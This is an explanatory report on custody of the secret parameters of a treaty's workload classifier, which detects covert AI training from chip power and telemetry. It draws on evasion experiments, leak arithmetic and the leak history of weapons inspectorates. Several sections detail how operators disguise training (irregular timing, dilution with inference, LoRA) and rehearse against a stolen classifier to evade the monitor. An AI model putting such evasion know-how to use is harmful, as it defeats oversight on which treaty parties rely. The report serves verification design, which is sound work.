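# Who should hold the secret parameters of a treaty's workload classifier

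## What a workload classifier is and which parts could be secret

A workload classifier is a program that infers from measurements of computing hardware what kind of work the hardware is doing. For AI chips, its main purpose is to determine whether they are training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to make it better at something, or running inference, which means using a trained model to do things like answer questions or write code. Some proposed international agreements on AI would limit training and leave inference mostly unrestricted. A classifier is one way to check that the operator (the state or company that runs the chips) complies. An operator who knows exactly how the classifier works can shape its training runs to avoid detection, so some designs keep part of the classifier secret. Rival states will not easily agree on who should hold that secret.

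No treaty with a workload classifier exists yet, and neither does an agency to run one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats a trusted verification system as something still to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

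### Why limit training and not inference

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a chip's basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could keep running.

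The reasons are mostly practical. New capabilities come largely from training, while inference on models that people already use is very valuable, and letting a country keep using its chips gives it a reason to join. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing anything dangerous. Their draft requires the operator to power the chips off when the verifier (whoever checks the operator's compliance) cannot get enough assurance. A working classifier therefore lets valuable hardware stay on, but the hardware might have to be shut off if anyone can fool the classifier.

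The classifier would probably not work alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. Some people doubt that this check is worth much. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the share of computing spent on training is too coarse a measure to stop covert development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worried that an operator could disguise training as inference by running it, say, 20 percent slower, a slowdown that a state could easily accept.

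### From measurements to a verdict

Training and inference look different from outside because they involve different work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) splits a training step into three phases. The forward pass runs data through the model, the backward pass works out how each of the model's weights should change, and the optimizer update makes the changes. Inference has only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times the energy of inference on it. During the optimizer update, the chip mostly waits on memory, and its power draw drops briefly and deeply.

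These differences show up in telemetry (measurements of hardware activity such as power, temperature and memory use). Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA's chips report about themselves, taken once a second. They cut the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and computed 166 features, or summary numbers, for each window, such as the average power, its spread, and how strongly the power draw repeats after ten seconds. They then fitted a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each apply a branching series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Together the trees produce a score between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the chip is training.

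A threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. The verifier can change the threshold without refitting anything. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for covert training to set it low and tolerate false alarms, and a cloud company to set it high to avoid accusing its customers.

A classifier that used only the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, rather than 166 features, would flag a lot of inference as training. The same team tried 286 non-training set-ups on one chip, and in 101 of them the ratio fell inside the range typical of training. The pattern over time separates training from inference much better.

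Gargiulo and Kulp arrived at a similar design in a different way. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single chip, sampled it ten million times a second, and computed 30 features from each five-second recording. In a real inspection, the verifier would own the probe. The chip's own readings, by contrast, pass through software that the operator controls. An operator who can replay old readings can fool the classifier without knowing its secret parameters, so keeping them secret is useful only when the measurements can be trusted.

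### A toy classifier

A much smaller classifier is enough to show what a secret would protect. Suppose it has three features, each scaled from 0 to 1. Rhythm measures how regularly the power draw rises and falls. Dips measures how often it drops sharply. Traffic measures how much data the chip exchanges with its neighbours. The score is

score = 0.5 × rhythm + 0.3 × dips + 0.2 × traffic

and the alarm goes off at 0.60 or above. The numbers are invented, and so are the workloads below.

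| Workload | Rhythm | Dips | Traffic | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 | Pass |
| Undisguised training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | Alarm |
| Training with traffic cut back | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.71 | Alarm |
| Training with irregular timing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.58 | Pass |

An operator who doesn't know the weights might reasonably guess that the classifier detects training mainly by traffic. It slows the links between its chips, loses speed, and is still flagged. An operator who knows all four numbers makes the timing of its training steps irregular, and stops once rhythm is down to 0.4, which is low enough to avoid being flagged. Partial knowledge helps less. An operator who knows the weights but not the threshold knows what to change but not by how much. If it stops at a rhythm of 0.5, its score is 0.63, which is still above the threshold.

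An operator with a copy of the classifier can run it on its own workloads and adjust those workloads until the score falls. It doesn't need to read the 400 trees, which are harder to read than four numbers. A monitored operator that fully knows the classifier's internals has white-box knowledge, which produced the hardest disguise to detect in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments.

### What a verifier could withhold

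Here, "the parameters" means the features, weights or trees, and threshold, which together determine the classifier's output. A verifier could keep any of these secret, along with a few other things. The list below starts with what a verifier would replace least often and ends with what it could replace every day.

1. The type of model, such as a random forest. A verifier might keep the same type for years.
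2. The features: rhythm, dips and traffic in the toy.
3. The fitted weights or trees: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the toy. These change whenever the verifier refits the classifier on new recordings.
4. The threshold, which the verifier can change at any time.
5. The disguised examples, meaning recordings of training dressed up as something else, which the verifier uses in fitting. A thief would learn which tricks the classifier has already met and, by omission, which it hasn't.
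6. The times and places of sampling: which chips the verifier measures, and when. It can draw these afresh for every audit, so a stolen schedule soon goes out of date.

The order is rough, and one could argue for putting the disguised examples higher. Still, it shows that the parts that stay in force longest are, awkwardly, the ones that public research has already revealed.

Both research teams have published their type of model and their features. Both use random forests that first separate AI work from other work and then separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari also published the settings of their forest and a catalogue of 20 families of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings, 680 of them of disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) adds 23.4 hours of open recordings, including training with perturbed timing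 and training under a lowered power limit. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes another way to recognise training from power signals.

A state with all this could easily fit its own classifier. Its trees would differ from the treaty's, because the verifier would have fitted those on other recordings, probably from much larger clusters. But the same physics would push both classifiers towards similar features, so the state's own version is likely to be decent for rehearsal. How decent is an open question. If rehearsing on it works nearly as well as rehearsing on the treaty's classifier, keeping the treaty's classifier secret does little good.

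The threshold is harder to work out from published papers, but an operator could learn something about it whenever an alarm has a visible result, such as an inspection.

The disguised examples may be a better secret than they first appear. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did well on AI models that were not in its training data, but less well on a new kind of disguise. An operator could not learn from the public catalogues about disguises that the verifier's own staff invented and never published.

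If the sampling draws are random, they have no pattern to reconstruct. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a 2026 post by a newcomer to the field, proposes publishing the algorithm and keeping only the sampling secret, arguing that states that distrust each other will insist on inspecting the classifier anyway.

### Who could hold the secret

A custodian is any person or body that holds all or some of the secret parameters. The literature on AI verification has little on who that should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposed agreements, with rows for inspectors, cameras, chip registries and kill switches but none for custody of a detector's parameters. That alone proves little, since the paper sets aside proposals about institutional design. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*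 (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a long technical volume on tamper-proof monitors for AI chips, has only a couple of paragraphs on keeping classification logic secret. Harack and colleagues have a short appendix on combining transparent infrastructure with secret test content. One reason for the neglect may be that the classifier itself isn't finished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification among the problems still to solve.

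Pieces of four designs do exist, here and in other fields.

- One agency holds the parameters. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes an international agency for AI computing on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and a body like that would be the obvious custodian.
- Several parties generate or hold the parameters jointly, so that none of them has the whole. They might split the secret into pieces, some agreed number of which recover it (threshold sharing). Baker and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for enforcement, which would need the approval of more than one party.
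- The custodian commits to the parameters and discloses them later. It publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the secret without revealing it, and opens the parameters once they are out of use.
- The verifier rotates the parameters, replacing them on a schedule or after a suspected leak, so that stolen knowledge goes stale.

These mix easily. An agency could commit to its parameters each quarter, disclose them at the end of it and bring in new ones.

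One can compare such arrangements by asking who could leak the secret, who could rig it, and who could prove that the verifier applied it as agreed. In the toy example, anyone who has seen the four numbers can leak them, including the contractor who fitted the weights and whoever maintains the computer that stores them. A custodian could rig the classifier crudely by quietly raising the threshold to 0.85 for one country's data centres. That country could then train without disguise, since undisguised training scores 0.83. One subtler method is a backdoor, a hidden property that a classifier's maker plants so that chosen workloads pass.

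Proof that a score came from the agreed weights matters most when a state is accused. A state that scores 0.63 will want evidence that nobody made up different weights for the occasion, and its rivals will want the same evidence when it passes. Showing everyone the weights would satisfy them but destroy the secret. Custody is difficult mostly because the parameters have to be checked and kept secret at the same time.

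### One-sided leaks and covert adversaries

In a one-sided leak, one treaty party learns the parameters while the others believe the parameters are still secret. This is probably worse than publication, even though fewer people learn the secret.

If the toy classifier's four numbers appeared in a newspaper, every operator could hold its training at 0.58, and everybody would know it. The verifier would stop treating a pass as reassuring. It would refit the classifier, rely more on inspectors and whistleblowers or, as a last resort, have the chips switched off. If one state's spies got the numbers instead, nobody would take these steps. That state would train at 0.58 and the log would record a pass, while its rivals kept holding back because they trusted the log. Baker and colleagues point out that states want verification because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.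 A one-sided leak produces that restraint, and the classifier's verdicts help to hide it. Even a false rumour of a leak does damage, because a custodian would struggle to prove that nobody had copied a file.

Secrecy can still be useful after one party obtains the secret parameters, because the classifier continues to work on everyone else, whereas publishing them would show every operator how to evade the classifier. This could matter a lot in a treaty with dozens of members, few of which have strong intelligence services. It matters much less if the treaty is mainly a bargain between two great powers and one of them has the parameters.

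How useful the secret parameters are to a cheater also depends on whether it minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, from an overt one, which doesn't mind being caught. An overt adversary can do without the parameters, because it can keep altering its training until the classifier stops flagging it. A covert adversary can't experiment like that on the real classifier, because every failed attempt may leave a record, and a verifier with a better classifier can recheck old records later. It therefore gains the most from a stolen copy, which it can test in private as often as it likes. When a state breaks the treaty openly, detection matters little, and Scher and colleagues rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disrupting the project.

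## A stolen classifier put to the test

Rahman and Tajdari have come closest to measuring how useful a stolen classifier is. In June 2026, they reported a five-round contest between a monitor and an evader, in which they played both sides. In the last round, they gave the evader the monitor's classifier.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop card to the B200, a large data-centre chip. They disguised 421 of the 867 training runs. The non-training runs were inference and other heavy computing, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was the random forest described above. In each round they designed new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weak points, measured how many got past it, and then refitted it with the new disguises added to its examples.

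A classifier fitted on eight of the chip models was at least 99 percent accurate on the ninth. This could let a verifier use one classifier at every site, but it also means that one theft could expose them all.

### Before the theft

Over the whole collection, the forest classified 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the windows that contained no training. A chip doing only permitted work runs through 2,880 windows a day, so it would set off about 88 false alarms daily. A verifier would have to raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, and either would make it easier to hide training.

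The 98.2 percent figure also slightly overstates the classifier's performance, because the classifier had usually seen other runs of the same kind of work. To see how it handled unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family of disguises, fitted the classifier on everything else, and tested it on the missing family. Across the 18 families they built without giving the evader the classifier's internals, it averaged 95.2 percent. It caught nine of these families every time, but caught the hardest one only 59 percent of the time.

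This 95 percent is the nearest available figure for how well a secret classifier works, but it could be too low or too high. The same two people built the classifier and the disguises, so even in the early rounds they knew which weaknesses to target. A real operator without a stolen copy would know less and might evade the classifier less often. On the other hand, the test let the classifier learn from similar disguises first. The second round's classifier caught only 48 to 57 percent of the third round's disguises, so a new kind of disguise can greatly reduce detection even when nobody has stolen the classifier.

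### The white-box round

In the fifth round, the evader had white-box knowledge of the classifier from round four and could tailor its training to evade it. The classifier detected 6 percent of attempts that used the most effective disguise and 100 percent of those that used the least effective ones.

Rahman and Tajdari then refitted the classifier on the new disguises, and it caught all of them. They also repeated the test with one family left out. The refitted classifier averaged 87.4 percent against a disguised form of full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and 42.6 percent against a disguised form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes far fewer numbers. People tend to quote the second figure, which rests on only three variants.

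| What the evader knew | State of the classifier | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| No internals | Had not seen this family of disguises | 95% on average, 59–100% by family |
| Full internals | Unchanged since the theft | 6–100% |
| Internals of the previous version | Refitted, but had not seen this family | 43–87% |
| Internals of the previous version | Refitted on these disguises | 100% |

In the third row, the evader knew only the classifier that the refitted one replaced. The 43–87 percent range therefore applies when the verifier has noticed the theft and switched to new parameters that are still secret. If the verifier hasn't noticed, the second row applies, as it would if every version of the classifier were public. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hardening a classifier against a few white-box attacks makes others much less effective. One round is weak evidence for that, and they call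 for more rounds to find out whether an evader that knows the classifier's internals can always win and how much speed it would lose.

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance". They say the operator would not normally see the classifier, so white-box knowledge corresponds to a developer infiltrating the governing agency, stealing the classifier and arranging its training to beat it. The one worse case they mention is a developer who also swaps the agency's classifier for a rigged one and compromises the monitored chips. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that a treaty should assume white-box knowledge from the start. Somewhat oddly, given the scenario, the three hardware protections that Rahman and Tajdari ask for all guard against tampering with the readings, their transmission or the monitoring program, and none would stop an insider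 from copying the classifier.

The theft may account for less of the drop in detection than it first appears. In the third round, an evader without the classifier's internals used dilution, which mixes training with inference. When the classifier had not seen that family, it detected 87.3 percent of it, compared with 87.4 percent for the white-box version with full fine-tuning. Once the verifier had refitted the classifier, the stolen knowledge therefore seems to have given the evader almost no advantage on full fine-tuning. The knowledge was useful mainly before the refit. The earlier rounds had no disguised LoRA to compare with the 42.6 percent, but another experiment did.

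### Does a better sensor make the secret less valuable?

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp published results from the verifier-owned current probe described above. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that were not in its fitting data. They then tested four disguises, each time fitting the classifier without the disguise being tested. It caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth, diluted LoRA again, 48 to 88 percent of the time.

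They gave no evader the classifier's internals, but LoRA was still hard to detect. This suggests that much of its success in the white-box round did not depend on access to those internals. The comparison is loose because the sensors and the exact disguises differ.

An added rule raised detection of this disguise to at least 98 percent. The rule searches directly for the brief, deep dip in power that comes with an optimizer update, whereas the forest summarises a whole five-second recording, of which the dip takes up about 1 percent. This is good evidence that fast sensors capture information that slower ones miss. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule for a disguise they had already seen evade detection, and nobody has tried to beat it while knowing how it works.

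A better sensor could make the secret less valuable by ensuring that every disguise slows training substantially, whether or not the operator knows the parameters. The four disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 percent, more than the 20 percent slowdown that worried Scher and Thiergart. But those disguises were made without a copy of the classifier. An operator with a copy could disguise its training just enough to fool the classifier, as in the toy example, and might lose less speed.

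A better sensor also doesn't guarantee a better classifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* independently tests two forests that Gargiulo and Kulp published, using new recordings from the same type of chip. The forest fitted without disguised examples missed one run of hidden training entirely, and a thief with a copy of a classifier could look for blind spots like this in private. The forest fitted with disguised examples caught that run, but flagged every window of permitted inference in which a model was reading its prompt. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of these results.

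The best argument for doing without secret parameters comes from a much cruder sensor. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility and assumed that the operator knows the detector, its parameters and its threshold. The detector looks for the regular rhythm of training steps, roughly one a second, and tracks it as it drifts. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows. The strongest disguise they found hid 73 percent of the windows. By accumulating evidence over a full day, however, the detector caught 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one run in a thousand. With the disguise, the operator also needed 93 percent more computing to train its model equally well.

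A detector with no secrets can do fairly well if it monitors for long enough and if hiding adds a lot of overhead. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the power data came from a model of a data centre and the 93 percent came from training a very small language model.

About one run in eight would also have escaped this test, however long it lasted, and an operator could smooth out the beat with batteries between the chips and the meter. Power readings also have a limit that doesn't depend on what the verifier keeps secret. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that in the worst case even a perfect power meter can't rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity, though the tightest added restrictions reduce this to 0.059 times.

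Rahman is also moving towards physical sensors, because an operator could fake the chips' own readings. The Manifund funding page *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* lists a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors among the planned equipment.

### What a leak does to the odds

Suppose the parameters leak to the operator with probability q. The classifier catches training at one rate while they are secret and at another once the operator knows them, so

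expected detection = (1 − q) × rate when secret + q × rate when known.

Take 95 percent as the rate when secret, 43 percent as the rate when known, and a 30 percent chance of a leak. The 30 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. Then

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.665 + 0.129 = 0.794,

or about 79 percent. The 43 percent assumes that the verifier noticed the theft and refitted the classifier. If it didn't notice, the rate when known could be as low as 6 percent, and expected detection falls to about 68 percent. If it did notice and the operator used full fine-tuning, the rate is 87 percent and the leak hardly matters.

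| Rate when known | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (noticed, full fine-tuning) | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| 43% (noticed, LoRA) | 90% | 79% | 64% |
| 6% (unnoticed, best attack) | 86% | 68% | 42% |

These figures are too high because the formula treats the decision to train as unrelated to the leak, whereas a covert adversary is much more likely to train when it has a copy. Suppose it always trains if it has a copy and otherwise trains one time in ten. With q = 0.3, out of 100 cases, it trains with a copy in 30 and without one in 7. At the same detection rates of 43 and 95 percent, the classifier catches about 13 of the 30 and nearly all of the 7. That is roughly 20 out of 37, or 53 percent, compared with the 79 percent that the simple formula gives.

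In the other 63 cases the operator doesn't train at all because it fears getting caught. Detection rates don't measure this deterrence, which may be most of the secret's value.

### Large clusters, states and whole training runs

All these rates come from small experiments or simulations. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in a single machine, while the largest training runs spread over many machines. Scale might help the verifier, since chips that train together exchange a lot of data in recognisable patterns. The refitted classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the training disguised across several chips, even when it had not seen that family of disguises. But all four families of these multi-chip disguises date from the fourth round, before the evader had the classifier's internals, so nobody knows how well a stolen classifier would detect disguised training on a large cluster.

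Neither team faced an adversary comparable to a state. Rahman and Tajdari wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit for AI, and did not try rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chip. A state could hire people to spend months rewriting that code and testing it against a copy of the classifier. It might also attack the telemetry, which the experiment assumed had not been tampered with.

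The rates are also a poor guide to detection over a whole training run, which can last for months. Windows in a run aren't independent, because an operator that finds a working disguise will keep using it. If they were independent, a classifier with a 43 percent chance of catching each window would have a 99.6 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. Even with a 6 percent chance per window, it would have a 46 percent chance over ten. But in the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues found that 15 of 200 runs with the strongest disguise set off the detector in 2 percent of windows or fewer, hardly more than the 1 percent for permitted work.

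False alarms accumulate as well. At 3 percent per window, ten independent windows of permitted work have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one. A verifier therefore needs a rule for how many alarms within a given period count as a detection. An operator who knew that rule could limit its training to stay just below the threshold, so a custodian might have to keep the rule secret too.

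## An international agency as sole holder: the record of weapons inspectorates

In the simplest arrangement, one international agency fits the classifier, stores it, updates it and runs it on telemetry from the monitored data centres, and the treaty's members never see the parameters. Such an agency would be fairly easy to set up, and everyone would know whom to blame for a leak. But one dishonest employee or one break-in could expose the whole classifier.

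### Four jobs and who must see the parameters

The four jobs need very different levels of access.

The engineers who fit the classifier have to see nearly everything, because they choose the features, invent the disguised examples and set the threshold. A handful of people could do this, but they would need recordings from large clusters, which few states and companies own. Whoever supplied the recordings would know some of the training data, even if they never saw the finished classifier.

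The agency can encrypt the parameters, so nobody needs to read them to store them, but whoever holds the keys could still read them.

A computer needs the parameters to run the classifier, but no person does. Inspectors can send telemetry to the agency's headquarters, where analysts see only the scores. If states refuse to let telemetry leave the country, the agency has to put a copy of the classifier in every data centre, on the operator's premises. The United Nations brief describes confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs, but warns that some states could probably break it. The classifier might be safer in the mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which would run computations without exposing either side's secrets.

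**Updating.** The people who update the classifier see what the fitters see, plus the disguises that recently got past it. This is probably the most useful of the four jobs for a spy, because it shows where the classifier is failing now.

Member governments do none of these jobs, but they will still want to see the parameters, because they fund the agency and its verdicts affect them. Showing them the parameters would risk a leak. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and Reuters had seen it by early June, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

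### The rules on secrets

The IAEA's written rules are strict. Its Statute forbids the director general and staff, including guards, to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. Each member state promises not to try to influence them. The agency's safeguards document, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, adds that employees may share confidential information only with the director general and with colleagues whom the director general has authorised to receive it because their duties require it.

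The treaty that bans chemical weapons has an annex on confidentiality. Acts Online's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lists its four parts, which cover general principles, the conduct of staff, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and responses to breaches or alleged breaches.

A classifier agency could copy most of this, but the existing rules mainly stop inspectors from passing on the secrets of the states they inspect. The agency would instead have to keep its own secret, the classifier's parameters, from those states.

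Outsiders also find it hard to check how an inspectorate handles information. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* reported that the IAEA's board had never announced its 1996 decision to release documents after two years.

### Iran and the agency's questions

The closest match to a stolen classifier is a theft of the IAEA's plans. In the early 2000s, the agency was investigating whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. According to *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, Wall Street Journal, 2022), Iranian officials obtained confidential agency reports between 2004 and 2006 through what they called "intelligence methods." They wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

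The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* retells the Journal's story in more detail. In May 2004, Iranian officials received an agency document that set out what the agency knew about a heavy-water site near Arak and listed 18 questions it intended to ask. Iran's intelligence service also gave officials three days' warning of an inspection there. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told the Journal that Iran "could design answers that admit to what the IAEA already knows" and hide the rest more effectively. An operator would use a stolen classifier in much the same way, disguising only what the classifier detects.

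The evidence comes from an interested party. Israeli agents took the papers from a Tehran archive in 2018, and the Journal got them from the intelligence agency of a country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme. NDTV's *Israel Accuses Iran Of Using UN's Stolen Documents To Evade Nuclear Probe* (2022) pointed out that the story appeared while Israel was trying to stop the revival of the 2015 nuclear deal. However, a former IAEA official told the Journal that the documents were authentic. The IAEA declined to comment. The Algemeiner's *Israel Says Iran Stole Classified Docs From UN Atomic Agency* quoted the reply of Iran's foreign minister that "the Zionists are spreading a lot of lies".

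Three years later the agency itself made a similar accusation. Its May 2025 report cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said this happened "a few years ago", so it may not be the same theft. NDTV reported that he said no when asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and handed over. Iran's official reply, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), called the accusation slander and complained that the agency had offered no proof.

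According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the documents included questions for upcoming inspections, and the agency's report did not discuss how Iran got them. If the Journal's account is right, the earlier theft was a one-sided leak that may have lasted up to 14 years. It came to light because someone else later stole from Iran.

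Iran accuses the agency of leaking to Iran's enemies. In November 2026 the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that Grossi was passing them information, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Ten days later a foreign ministry spokesman blamed US and European pressure for agency reports appearing early in Western media, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

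Iran has also objected strongly to much smaller lapses. After an inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant in May 2025, two inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them on site. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and said it regretted the oversight. In August, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iran called the episode a breach of its agreement and rejected the two inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls that decision unjustified because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and no breach of confidentiality had occurred. A classifier agency that mislaid a laptop could expect a similar complaint and would have more trouble showing that the lapse did no harm.

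### National intelligence services inside a UN inspectorate

Iran's suspicion has a precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, January 1999) reported that the United States had listened intermittently, for nearly three years, to the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. UN inspectors had secretly installed the equipment. In 1996 and 1997 they carried ordinary commercial receivers, and the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. By 1998 an American device was sending intercepts by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

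UNSCOM knew about at least some of this, but apparently not all of it. Its cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad through relay equipment that American technicians installed and operated. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the technicians also hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders. The Post's sources said UNSCOM neither authorised this operation nor benefited from it.

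Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that US officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspectors' mission. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that when the story of the antennas came out, a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, had already said in January, "Are we spies? Absolutely not." The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes him alongside a report that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had seen what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped with the eavesdropping. The Arms Control Association thought the January and February reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

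Butler could have been sincere about the antennas, because the head of an agency may not know what its suppliers have built into its equipment. A classifier agency would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. Its best engineers would come from the few countries with large AI companies, perhaps on loan from their governments. Its computers would contain chips from very few suppliers, since one company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. The brief recommends that several countries audit the hardware and software for backdoors, and notes that rivals may struggle to find a third party they all trust.

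### The attempt on the chemical weapons inspectorate

Outsiders can also try to break in. On 13 April 2018 a team from Russian military intelligence tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The men had set up in the hotel next door and parked a hired car with its boot facing the building. The boot held an antenna and equipment for intercepting the OPCW's wifi and log-in codes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russia cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog* (2018). Dutch officials were unsure whether the operation was connected to the OPCW's investigation of the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*.

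Dutch intelligence had been watching the men for days and stopped them with British help. The OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands, which as host country is responsible for protecting the headquarters. A classifier agency would probably need similar protection from a national intelligence service, and that service would be well placed to copy the secret parameters.

### Compartments, mixed teams and isolated machines

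The known leaks show which remedies suit which kinds of leak, but they are poor evidence of how often inspectorates leak, because a successful one-sided leak stays hidden.

Compartments limit how many people can betray the secret, and the IAEA's need-to-know rule already provides for them. Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The 1 percent is an invented figure. With five people, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. With 50 people it is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the agency lets only its fitters see the parameters or everyone who works on the system. Even with five people, if a leak would go unnoticed and cut detection from 95 to 6 percent, expected detection at the end of the decade is 59 percent. Replacing the parameters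 every year would cut the risk to any one version to about 5 percent, although a spy who keeps the job can steal each new version.

Mixed-nationality teams are better at preventing rigging than leaks. If an American and a Chinese engineer both have to approve every change, neither can quietly raise the threshold for one country. But both can read the parameters, so either could pass them to their own government. A team from small neutral states might reduce that risk, but it would probably have less experience with large AI clusters, and a great power could still recruit one of its members.

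States will also want a say in who joins the team. Iran withdrew its approval of some inspectors from three European states after those states acted against it on the IAEA's board. In its 2025 reply, Iran said that nobody could reasonably expect it to trust them fully. If every treaty member could veto the people who fit the classifier's parameters, few qualified people might be left.

An air-gapped machine, which has no connection to any outside network, would have been a good defence against the car in The Hague. It would do much less against an employee who copies a file or a technician who hides a transmitter in the machine before delivery. The gap is also hard to maintain, because telemetry has to go in and verdicts have to come out every day for a great many chips. One-way links would help with the telemetry, but the verdicts would still carry information out.

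### Giving each holder a different copy

None of these measures shows who leaked, and nobody has publicly explained how Iran got the agency's questions. An agency could trace a leaked copy by giving each holder slightly different parameters. In a forest of 400 trees, it could choose five trees and alter a different combination of them for each holder, in ways that hardly affect the verdicts. Since each of the five is either altered or not, this distinguishes 2^5 = 32 holders. If a copy turned up in a foreign archive, the pattern of changes would identify the holder it came from.

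But a copy has to turn up first, and a state that steals a classifier has no reason to publish it. The Iranian papers took about 14 years to turn up, and Israel, not the agency, found them.

The agency could instead make the copies differ enough to show up in the thief's behaviour. Suppose one site's copy of the toy classifier has a threshold of 0.58 and another's has 0.62. An operator whose workloads keep scoring just under 0.58, wherever they run, has probably seen the first site's copy. But a workload that scores 0.60 would set off an alarm at the first site and pass at the second, and states would reasonably object to that. A careful thief could also avoid exposure by staying well below every plausible threshold.

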